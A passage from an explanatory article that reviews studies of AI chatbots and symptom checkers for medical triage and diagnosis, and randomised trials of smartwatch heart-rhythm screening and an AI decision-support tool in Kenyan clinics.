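The control group did better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If about a third of chatbot users succeeded, the control group's success rate was roughly 47 per cent. Control participants were also more likely to name the serious conditions that doctors would want to rule out. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, and none did well. Overall, 43 per cent of responses were right, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options, and participants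 in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

On their project's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". Their results support this for working out what might be wrong, but show only that the chatbots did not help people decide where to go for care.

### Where the information went missing

The transcripts show that accuracy fell at two points. In conversation with participants, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7 per cent of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0 per cent and Command R+ in 73.2 per cent, an average of 68.6. Accuracy had therefore fallen about 26 percentage points from the original 94.9 per cent by the time the models made their suggestions, and it fell at least another 34 between those suggestions and the participants' final answers.

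The earlier loss came partly from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which limited what the model was likely to say. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors interview them.

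The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One user's chatbot correctly advised seeking emergency care, while the other's recommended lying down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model gave part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. In two cases, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details.

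The later loss is harder to blame on the models' medical knowledge, since the right condition was already on the screen. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they were barely better at picking out the right suggestions than someone choosing at random from the chatbot's list.

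Bean and colleagues then found that two cheaper tests would not have predicted these results. The first was medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while its users scored below 20 per cent. The second test replaced each participant with an LLM playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. Companies often rely on tests of this kind before a launch because recruiting people is slower and more expensive.

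The experiment has two main weaknesses. The participants were acting, so they read about symptoms instead of feeling them and had no reason to fear a wrong answer. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave things out. The control group also had an unusually good alternative in the NHS website, which gives advice on the same levels of care the study asked about. People in a country without such a site might have gained more from a chatbot.

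The models are also old. OpenAI has released several generations since GPT-4o, but as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have published a study that repeats the test with newer models and human participants. Better models might recover some of the earlier loss by asking more questions, but it is less clear that they would recover the later one, which depends on how the chatbot presents its suggestions and what the user does with them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

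### The ChatGPT Health triage test

Within weeks of ChatGPT Health's launch in January 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York had tested its triage. It under-triaged 51.6 per cent of emergencies, the result that attracted most attention. No human users took part in the test, which Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 vignettes, two for each of 30 scenarios. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs.

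Each of the 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which gave 960 answers in total. The patient was Black or white, and male or female. In half the variants a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and in half the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance or transport. Three physicians had decided which of four levels of care was right for each vignette.

Only four of the vignettes were emergencies with a single correct answer:

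- 4 vignettes × 16 variants = 64 answers
- 33 of the 64 recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department
- 33 ÷ 64 = 51.6 per cent

The four vignettes covered two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers (88 per cent) and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 (16 per cent). All five ketoacidosis errors occurred when laboratory results were included, and the recommendation was right all 16 times when only symptoms were given. The 64 answers are therefore mostly repeated tests of two cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health did not under-triage any of them in 128 answers. Including those answers would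 bring the under-triage rate to 33 in 192, or 17 per cent.

The asthma result is still a concern. The patient had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. When the vignette included blood results, ChatGPT Health's explanation identified a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the system recognises classic emergencies but struggles when the danger lies in how an illness is progressing. This is plausible because a single message describes only one moment, but two illnesses are too few to establish the pattern.

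ChatGPT Health over-triaged 64.8 per cent of the cases that people could safely manage at home, mostly by suggesting a routine appointment, but sent none of them to the emergency department. The over-triage rate was 34.4 per cent when the vignette included test results and 95.3 per cent when it gave only symptoms, which is all that most people at home can provide.

In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3 per cent of answers when friends or family offered reassurance, compared with 3.3 per cent when they did not. Most of the shifted answers were still within what the physicians considered acceptable. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but the sample was too small to rule out a meaningful one.

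A banner linking to a suicide crisis line also appeared unpredictably. For one patient who described suicidal thoughts and a method, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message gave only symptoms and in none when the same message also included normal blood test results. The researchers then tried 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared in only four.

### The Macquarie replication

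The Mount Sinai prompt resembled an exam, requiring the model to choose one of four letters, rely only on the information in the message, ask no questions and state its confidence. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that nobody uses a chatbot this way. The team, most of them at Macquarie University in Sydney, tested how far the format had caused the errors.

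An early experiment suggested that requiring models to answer with a letter had caused most of their triage errors. The researchers wrote an asthma case and asked five models for either a letter or an ordinary reply. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 letter answers but recommended it in all 25 ordinary replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in none of its 25 letter answers but recommended it in all 25 ordinary replies. Anthropic's two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In an earlier version of the paper, the team concluded that natural conversation corrects the models' triage.

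They then repeated the experiment with the 60 vignettes that Ramaswamy and colleagues had released, and the effect reversed. Six models answered each vignette in four formats. An LLM wrote the patient-style version of each case, and a clinician checked that the facts and the urgency had not changed.

| Wording and answer format | Right level of care, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergency vignettes |
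|---|---|---|
| Original wording, exam format | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, ordinary reply | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style wording, ordinary reply | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style wording, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the share of emergencies under-triaged ranged from 17 to 50 per cent. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew their claim that natural conversation improves triage in general. They now claim only that output format can greatly raise or lower the measured error rate.

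The content of the ordinary replies explains much of the 50 per cent. Every reply counted as under-triage fell into the category "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". The replies to the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no test results typically gave ketoacidosis as the likely cause. They recommended checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. LLM judges had to assign each reply one of four levels, and they scored the main recommendation without its conditions. A clinician who reviewed two of the replies on the hardest cases considered them appropriate and safe.

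Across all the vignettes, 60 per cent of ordinary replies made going to hospital conditional on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37 per cent asked the patient a question. The test ended before the patient could answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues see this as a flaw in the measurement, and they are probably right for a patient who reads carefully and has a glucose meter. However, the Oxford participants often failed to act on correct suggestions already in front of them, so patients may also fail to follow a conditional instruction, which adds a step they can get wrong.

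According to the answer key, the asthma patient with no test results should go to the emergency department, but in every format the six models usually did not send him there. They did so in 4 of 12 attempts in the exam format, 1 of 6 ordinary replies to the original wording, and none of 12 ordinary replies to the patient-style wording. The clinician who reviewed the replies doubted that a patient who could still speak in full sentences needed to go, so the answer key is open to dispute.

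The replication doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The product was not available in Australia, so the researchers tested the general models behind several chatbots. They also used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. On those 60 variants, in the data that Ramaswamy and colleagues released, ChatGPT Health chose an acceptable level of care 80.0 per cent of the time, close to the other models' 81.8 per cent, and under-triaged one emergency out of four. The 51.6 per cent figure is best read as evidence that the product can miss serious illness, not as the share of emergencies it misses.

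Linzmayer and colleagues found the same effect of format on a much larger set of cases. All 12 models over-triaged less and under-triaged more in their ordinary replies than when they had to choose a level of care. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate model when choosing a level, but its under-triage rate rose from 7 to 26 per cent in ordinary replies. GPT-5.4 was right 77 per cent of the time in both formats, but its under-triage rate rose from 9 to 18 per cent. An LLM judged these replies too, so some of the rise may again come from conditional advice that the judge scored as less urgent. Even so, a company could make the same model look cautious or relaxed by choosing how to test it.

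### Google's study of Fitbit users

Breda and colleagues, a Google team, tested diagnosis on people who were describing their own symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Fitbit users in the United States could open an experimental chatbot called SymptomAI in the Fitbit app, and 13,917 of them completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, all built on Google's Gemini models:

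- The user led the conversation, much as in an ordinary chatbot.
- The software asked a fixed set of standard medical questions, such as where the symptom was, when it began and what made it worse.
- The software covered the same ground but could skip questions that didn't apply.
- The software chose its own questions and updated its list of possible conditions after every answer.
- The software chose its own questions and gave its list only at the end.

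A total of 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, either straight away or two weeks later, and the researchers measured top-5 accuracy against it. All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the user-led one, by about 28 per cent on average. The two versions based on standard questions reached 77.5 per cent and the two that chose their own questions reached 72.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is the best evidence so far that a chatbot does better when it conducts the interview.

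The comparison with doctors is weaker. For 517 of the conversations, two clinicians read the transcript, with SymptomAI's suggestions removed, and each wrote a differential diagnosis. A third clinician ranked the three lists without knowing who had written them and preferred SymptomAI's in more than half of cases, where chance would give a third. SymptomAI's list was also more likely to include the diagnosis the participant reported. But the clinicians could not ask questions of their own, examine the patient or look anything up. When they felt confident in their diagnosis, they and SymptomAI did about equally well.

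All the accuracy figures also come from fewer than one in ten participants and depend on their memory and understanding of what a clinician told them. Before scoring, the researchers removed conversations in which the user wrote fewer than ten words and those that a Gemini model classified as too thin to assess. This excluded people who told the software too little, a major source of failure in the Oxford study. The filter probably raised the user-led version's score most, so the advantage of interviewing may be larger than it appears, but the tool would do worse with everyone included.

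The study also measured what was in SymptomAI's list, not what participants believed afterwards. Its results are therefore more comparable to the 69 per cent of Oxford conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition than to the 34.5 per cent of answers in which the participant named one. In a separate sample of 1,509 members of a general consumer panel, top-5 accuracy was 72.6 per cent, against 77.7 per cent for the Fitbit users. This suggests the result isn't limited to people who wear fitness trackers, although the panel members described their symptoms in a structured survey instead of a chat.

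### Google's study in a Boston clinic

Google has also tried a diagnostic chatbot on patients who were about to see a doctor. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston typed their symptoms to AMIE, an experimental system built on Gemini, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked questions, summarised what it had understood so that the patient could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit. Eight weeks later, three physicians worked out the final diagnosis from each patient's records.

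AMIE listed the final diagnosis first for 55 (56 per cent) of the 98 patients who completed both the chat and the appointment, in its top three for 73 and in its top seven for 88. Evaluators who did not know which were AMIE's rated its lists and treatment plans about as highly overall as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and better value.

A physician watched every chat over a video call and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, but never had to. The preprint records three occasions when the supervisor stepped in to clarify or correct something, including one when AMIE wrongly placed a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which summarises the version in *The Lancet*, reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots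 could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* turned the absence of stops into a claim of safety. An event that does not occur in 100 trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3 per cent, and these were low-risk patients under constant supervision.

The clinic's staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care. Patients also had to have a single complaint, have English as their main language, already belong to the clinic and use a computer instead of a phone. The researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Two patients had to drop out because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint they had booked for, which also happens in ordinary practice.

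The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. AMIE's suggestions may also have influenced some of the diagnoses it was scored against, which would raise its accuracy score. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the record reflects a clinician's judgement, often that of the doctor who saw the patient and had been sent AMIE's list. Of the 60 survey responses from doctors, 44 came from those who had read the transcript or summary before the visit, and the doctor found it helpful in 33 of those. AMIE scored somewhat higher on the cases without a confirming test, although those cases may be easier.

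*Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication on Google's website on 8 October. Every patient in the study used the chatbot, so it can't show that the chatbot improved any relationship. Google has begun a randomised study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, that could provide better evidence. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes the study, but the company has not yet reported results.

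### What separates good results from poor ones

In the studies with the best results, the software led the questioning. MAI-DxO chose its own questions, AMIE worked through a structured interview, and SymptomAI improved when it asked users for details instead of relying on them to volunteer information. The Oxford participants led their own conversations and did badly. But the software also has to ask the right questions and use the answers well. The old symptom checkers always asked questions, and they still put the right condition first only about a third of the time.

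Recent consumer models still tend to give advice before the patient has answered any questions. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent vague opening messages to models that approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). One simulated patient reported vomiting and suggested food poisoning, then revealed over later messages that he had diabetes and had skipped his insulin. Across four such cases and three models, 9 of 12 first replies gave home-care advice. Most of these also asked questions, but a sick person might stop reading after the advice on bland food. When the models were given a short instruction to establish the urgency before advising, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice.

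The instruction was less successful at getting the decisive fact. In the vomiting case, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply when given the instruction, and none did without it. The study covered only four cases, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a company could make a model ask more questions before answering without training a new one. Many users might not stay for the extra questions. The chat version of Symptomate, which also interviews its users, lost almost half of them before the end.

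Results also depend on what a test allows the software and the user to do. A forced choice prevents the conditional advice that models usually give, and a single-message test ends before the patient can reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose letting the model ask its questions and supplying answers from a fixed script. That would test the software more fairly, but it would still leave out the Oxford problem, because a script doesn't reproduce users' wrong answers or their misreadings of the reply. Only studies with real users can test what people conclude and whether their health improves.

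Accuracy also depends on the model. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a 2025 preprint, ran 45 vignettes through 16 ChatGPT models and found that newer ones were no more accurate overall. The best, o1-mini, was right 78 per cent of the time. Taking the least urgent of several answers raised accuracy by four percentage points, so the models tended to err towards caution.

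More recent models differ considerably from one another. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three on questions about breathing problems. The under-triage rate was 4.7 per cent for ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.1, rising to 8, 16 and 22 per cent on the high-risk questions. The researchers put the questions to the models directly, so people typing their own would probably get worse answers from all three.

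Users usually can't tell which of these results applies to them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health once, in the weeks after its launch, and warned that its behaviour could change with updates. OpenAI has since redesigned the feature. Some of the failures found at Mount Sinai may be gone and new ones may have appeared, but the published results are for the January version.

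## Do patients end up healthier?

Better health depends on more than a correct answer. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman with the cough and fever that she may have pneumonia and should see a doctor that day. She has to understand the advice and act on it, a doctor has to be available at a price she can afford, and the treatment has to work. To use invented figures, if the answer is right nine times in ten and each of those four conditions is met eight times in ten, the chance that everything goes well is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 37 per cent. An accurate tool can therefore have a modest effect on patients' health.

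AI can identify an illness correctly without making the patient healthier. In the Oxford experiment, users often missed correct suggestions on the screen. In the Gallup survey, some people skipped a doctor's visit after consulting AI. Other patients can't afford an appointment or have to wait months for one. Many illnesses, such as colds, also clear up without treatment, so even a perfect answer can't improve the outcome much.

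Most studies assess only the tool's output. This was true of 184 of the 286 articles (64 per cent) in a 2026 scoping review, a survey that maps what researchers have studied. The other 102 looked at later effects, but these could still be intermediate results, such as what users understood or intended. The main exception is heart monitoring, where researchers have run randomised trials with thousands of people.

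### An Apple Watch trial in the Netherlands

*Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of EQUAL, a trial at two Dutch hospital centres. The researchers recruited 437 people aged 65 or over who had a raised risk of stroke. Their median age was 75. Half received an Apple Watch for six months and half received standard care. The researchers then compared how many new cases of atrial fibrillation were found in each group.

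Participants in the watch group wore the watch for at least 12 hours a day. When it flagged an irregular pulse, or when they felt symptoms, they held a finger to it for 30 seconds to record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Two cardiac nurses reviewed each recording within 24 hours and passed suspicious ones to a cardiologist. If the cardiologist confirmed a problem, the team called the patient.

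Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 21 of the 219 people with watches (9.6 per cent) and 5 of the 218 without (2.3 per cent), a difference of 7.3 percentage points. About 14 people therefore had to wear a watch for six months for one extra person to be diagnosed (the number needed to screen, 1 ÷ 0.073 = 13.7). More than half of the watch group's cases caused no symptoms, while all of the standard-care group's cases caused symptoms, according to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* (2026).

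Everyone with a diagnosis started an anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood less likely to clot, so the trial shows that a watch can lead to diagnosis and treatment. It found no clear difference in health outcomes between the groups. Each group had two major cardiovascular events: a stroke and a cardiovascular death among people with watches, and two heart attacks among those without. Emergency visits were slightly less common with a watch (5.9 against 8.3 per cent), though the difference could be due to chance. The trial had too few events to detect an effect on strokes.

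EQUAL shows what a watch can do as part of a health service. Its participants had nurses reading their recordings within a day and a cardiologist ready to prescribe, while someone who buys the same watch in a shop has neither. Apple lent the watches, and a Dutch foundation paid for the study.

### How often an alert is right

Of the 37 people in EQUAL whose watch labelled at least one recording as atrial fibrillation, 20 had it. The watch's positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, was therefore 54 per cent. That value depends on both the test and how common the condition is among the people tested.

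Sensitivity and specificity are properties of the test itself. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. The table shows results for 10,000 people who take a test with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, first where the condition is rare and then where it is common.

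| | 0.5% have the condition | 10% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 50 | 1,000 |
| Correct alerts (90% of them) | 45 | 900 |
| People without the condition | 9,950 | 9,000 |
| False alerts (5% of them) | about 498 | 450 |
| Positive predictive value | 45 of 543, about 8% | 900 of 1,350, about 67% |

The test is identical in both columns, but more than nine in ten alerts in the first are false. Few young adults have atrial fibrillation, so an alert is much less likely to be correct for a healthy 30-year-old than for a 75-year-old with high blood pressure. *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs*, a review of heart monitoring, reports that people aged 65 or over made up only 1.8 to 12.1 per cent of participants in the large company-sponsored Apple, Fitbit and Huawei studies.

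The Apple study followed 419,297 people with an average age of about 41, and 0.52 per cent of them received an alert. *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation* gives two figures for how often those alerts were right. Among alerted people who completed follow-up, an ECG patch found atrial fibrillation in only 34 per cent. That figure probably understates how many alerts were correct, because the patch arrived by post after the first alert, and an irregular rhythm that comes and goes may have stopped by then. When participants wore the patch and the watch at the same time, the patch confirmed 84 per cent of alerts, but these were later alerts among people the watch had already flagged.

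A positive result from the watch is more likely to be right among people already known to have atrial fibrillation. The American College of Cardiology's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in patients who had undergone ablation, which treats atrial fibrillation by scarring small areas of heart tissue. When the watch labelled a recording as atrial fibrillation, it was right 96 per cent of the time. That figure counts recordings and EQUAL's 54 per cent counts people, so they are not strictly comparable, but the difference is in the direction expected from the table. Patients with watches were also more likely to learn that the condition had come back, although the watch could not classify a third of the recordings.

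Repeated testing produces more false alerts. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts* analysed 3,820 people in Japan with high blood pressure who used a home ECG monitor for three months. The monitor displayed "possible AF" at least once for 1,700 of them, and physicians who checked the recordings confirmed AF in 220 (13 per cent) of these. If each reading had a 1 per cent chance of a false alert, someone who took 50 readings would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one. Apple's requirement that five of six recordings be irregular limits this problem but cannot remove it.

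European and American guidelines say that doctors should not prescribe anticoagulants based on a pulse notification alone, so a person who gets an alert needs an ECG before starting the drug. That person still has to reach a doctor, and may worry a good deal in the meantime. Jared Bunch, a cardiologist at the University of Utah who helps run the larger Heartline trial, told TCTMD that the benefits of detection have to be weighed against that anxiety.

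### Does finding more cases prevent strokes?

Doctors have tested heart screening with several devices, some far more sensitive than a watch. Of the four trials below, only EQUAL used a consumer device. In AMALFI, summarised in the American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025), older patients of British general practices received an adhesive ECG patch by post. GUARD-AF, reported in *Effect of Screening for Undiagnosed Atrial Fibrillation on Stroke Prevention*, also used a patch. In LOOP, a Danish trial, doctors implanted a small monitor under the skin.

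| Trial | People | Monitoring | Atrial fibrillation found, monitored against usual care | Strokes, monitored against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQUAL | 437 | Apple Watch, 6 months | 9.6% against 2.3% | 1 person against none |
| AMALFI | 5,040 | Patch, 14 days | 6.8% against 5.4% | 2.7% against 2.5% |
| GUARD-AF | 11,905 | Patch, 14 days | 5.0% against 3.3% | 0.7% against 0.6% |
| LOOP | 6,004 | Implant, about 3 years | 31.8% against 12.2% | 4.5% against 5.6% (including clots elsewhere) |

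Monitoring found more atrial fibrillation in every trial but did not significantly reduce strokes in any of them. GUARD-AF stopped early, well short of its planned size, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. LOOP's result leans towards fewer strokes with monitoring. STROKESTOP, a Swedish trial that invited people in their mid-seventies to record their own ECGs, found a small overall benefit. TCTMD fairly describes the earlier results as mixed.

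A possible explanation is overdiagnosis. Unlike a false alert, it identifies a condition the person really has, but one that would never have harmed them. Continuous monitors pick up short episodes without symptoms that no doctor would otherwise have noticed, and some of those episodes may never lead to a stroke. The person is still diagnosed and given a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

ARTESiA tested treatment in almost exactly this situation. It enrolled about 4,000 people whose pacemakers or similar implants had recorded brief, symptomless atrial fibrillation, and gave them either the anticoagulant apixaban or aspirin. According to the medical news site MDedge, apixaban led to 31 fewer strokes or clots elsewhere than aspirin, and 39 more major bleeds. The researchers still favoured treatment for patients with other risk factors, because a stroke destroys brain tissue permanently,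 while most people recover from a bleed.

ARTESiA and EQUAL together give a rough idea of the benefit from a watch:

- About 2,000 people took apixaban for three and a half years, so 2,000 ÷ 31 means that about 65 had to take it to prevent one stroke or clot.
- EQUAL needed 14 people with watches to find one extra case.
- 65 × 14 is about 900 people wearing a watch for six months to prevent one stroke or clot, with slightly more than one extra major bleed.

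The calculation assumes that atrial fibrillation found by a watch carries the same risk as that found by an implant, which nobody has established. The cases a watch finds may last longer and be more dangerous, which would make the benefit larger. But the result explains why a trial of 437 people found no effect on strokes.

How long the irregular rhythm lasts may also be a poor guide to who needs treatment. Heart Rhythm's *AI-Driven Analysis Finds Atrial Fibrillation Burden Not Tied to Stroke Risk* (2026) reports a new analysis of pacemaker data from another trial, NOAH-AFNET 6. Patients who spent more time in atrial fibrillation did not have more strokes than those who spent less. If that holds for watches, more alerts would not necessarily mean a higher risk of stroke.

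EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges* (2026), a commentary on EQUAL, argues that the worry about overdiagnosis goes too far, because early detection is not overdiagnosis when earlier treatment meaningfully reduces risk. Evidence for treatment has also become stronger. In SINGLE-AF, 1,803 South Korean patients with atrial fibrillation and an intermediate risk of stroke took an anticoagulant or nothing. After two years, the drug had reduced the combined rate of stroke, clots elsewhere, major bleeding and cardiovascular death by 69 per cent, according to the American College of Cardiology's *SINGLE-AF* (2026). Because that rate includes major bleeding, this is a net benefit. The patients were 60 on average, which suggests that treatment can help people younger than screening usually targets. But they already had a diagnosis, so the result may not extend to someone whose only sign is a few irregular minutes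 on a watch.

The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that people aged 65 to 74 may benefit more from watches than older people do. They bleed less on anticoagulants, lose more years of healthy life to a stroke, and see doctors less often. Watches would therefore be most useful to people who are old enough to have atrial fibrillation but well enough to rarely visit a clinic.

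Heartline could show whether any of this prevents strokes among watch owners. The trial enrolled 34,244 Americans aged 65 or over and finished in January 2025, according to BiotechHunter's *A Study to Investigate if Early Atrial Fibrillation (AF) Diagnosis Reduces Risk*. Researchers randomly assigned three participants to an Apple Watch and a heart-health app for every one who went without a watch (*The Heartline Experience*). They planned to present the results at the American College of Cardiology's meeting in late March 2026, but by early December the results on strokes still seemed to be unpublished.

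Even Heartline may not give a clear answer. The watch group would have had about 25,700 participants. If one stroke were prevented for every 900 wearers, the group would have about 29 fewer strokes, a difference that ordinary variation could hide. Heartline also recruited people over 65 in general, many at lower risk than EQUAL's patients, and required them to have an iPhone.

The *2026 Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society (APHRS) Guidelines (Part I)* (2026) say that letting people monitor themselves with validated devices "democratizes screening". They also report that no randomised trial has shown better clinical outcomes from checking people's heart rhythm at a single point in time, while longer monitoring reliably finds more cases and leads more people to start anticoagulants. Watches have therefore made detection available outside the clinic, but it is still unknown whether this wider detection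 prevents strokes.

### What happens after people consult a chatbot or symptom checker

Chatbots and symptom checkers have far less evidence behind them. AkuSym, one of the few randomised trials in real care, took place in Berlin with people who had come to emergency services with less urgent complaints. Some used the symptom checker Ada before seeing the doctor and the rest received usual care. Among 363 patients, the two groups were about equally satisfied with the consultation and about equally anxious. Doctors rarely felt that patients questioned their authority, a common fear about such tools.

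AkuSym's findings about the relationship between patient and doctor are reassuring, but everyone in the study had already made the most important decision, which was to seek care. The symptom checker therefore couldn't send anyone to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home, or keep away anyone who didn't need to go. The researchers also measured satisfaction rather than recovery.

Evidence on how people decide whether to seek care comes mostly from surveys such as Gallup's and KFF's, which did not match people's answers to their medical records. Researchers can't judge whether staying at home was a good decision without knowing how urgent the problem was.

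One case shows how the tools can do harm. In 2025 doctors in Seattle described a man of 60 who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not tell exactly what advice he got. When they asked a version of ChatGPT themselves, it listed bromide as a substitute for chloride without a specific health warning.

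Doctors in Austria reported in 2024 that a 63-year-old man developed double vision after a heart procedure and asked ChatGPT about it. The reply reassured him enough that he stayed at home, which delayed by a day the diagnosis of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood to the brain that often precedes a stroke. Chatbots probably do harm more often this way, by giving a plausible explanation that fits what the patient hopes is true, than by giving dangerous instructions.

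Chatbots have also helped some patients get a diagnosis or reach care. In 2023 the American television programme Today reported that a boy called Alex had seen 17 doctors in three years about chronic pain before his mother typed his scan report into ChatGPT. It suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue anchors the spinal cord and stretches it as a child grows. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis and operated. Peggy Dahl, whose cough turned out to be pneumonia, and Ayrin Santoso's mother in Indonesia also reached care after a chatbot recommended it.

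These cases cannot show whether chatbots do more good than harm, because nobody counts how often each happens. A family whose child finally gets a diagnosis has reason to talk about it, and OpenAI publicises such cases, including Santoso's. But someone wrongly reassured by a chatbot may never learn that the advice was the problem, unless a doctor asks or the case leads to a lawsuit.

ChatGPT has so many users that stories of both harm and benefit are inevitable. If one in 100,000 of the 300 million people who ask it health questions each week came to serious harm by delaying care, there would be 3,000 such cases a week. If two in 100,000 got lifesaving care sooner, there would be 6,000. These rates are invented, but a survey of a few thousand people would be far too small to detect either.

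Large studies of users have only just begun. Apple started a usage study of 200,000 people in November 2026, too recently to have results. A study that size can describe in detail what people do, but without a comparison group it can't show that a tool changed their health.

### A trial with clinicians in Kenya

The strongest evidence on whether an LLM improves patient outcomes comes from its use by clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 clinics owned by Penda Health, a private company, in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in medicine and often works without a senior colleague to consult.

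The trial tested AI Consult, a tool built into the clinics' electronic records. As the clinical officer types, GPT-4o reads the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice on any problem it flags. The officer doesn't have to ask a question and may ignore the advice. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and 9,691 patients remained after withdrawals.

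Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story by the American radio network NPR, describes the tool at its best. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow box advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

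Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit to find out whether treatment had failed. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or hospital care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

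Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinician had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose clinician did not. After adjustment, the odds of failure were about 23 per cent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1 (no difference), so the trial did not show a benefit.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

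Before adjustment, patients did slightly worse with the tool, with an odds ratio of 1.08, whereas the adjusted ratio of 0.77 favours the tool. The ratios most likely differ because the researchers randomised clinical officers rather than patients, and the two groups' patients happened to be spread differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and 401 to the control group, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585.

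If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, a group that draws more heavily on those clinics will look worse whatever the tool does. An example with invented numbers shows the effect:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, where failure is rare | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B, where failure is common | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 128 of 4,000 (3.2%) |
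| Both clinics together | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) | 136 of 5,000 (2.7%) |

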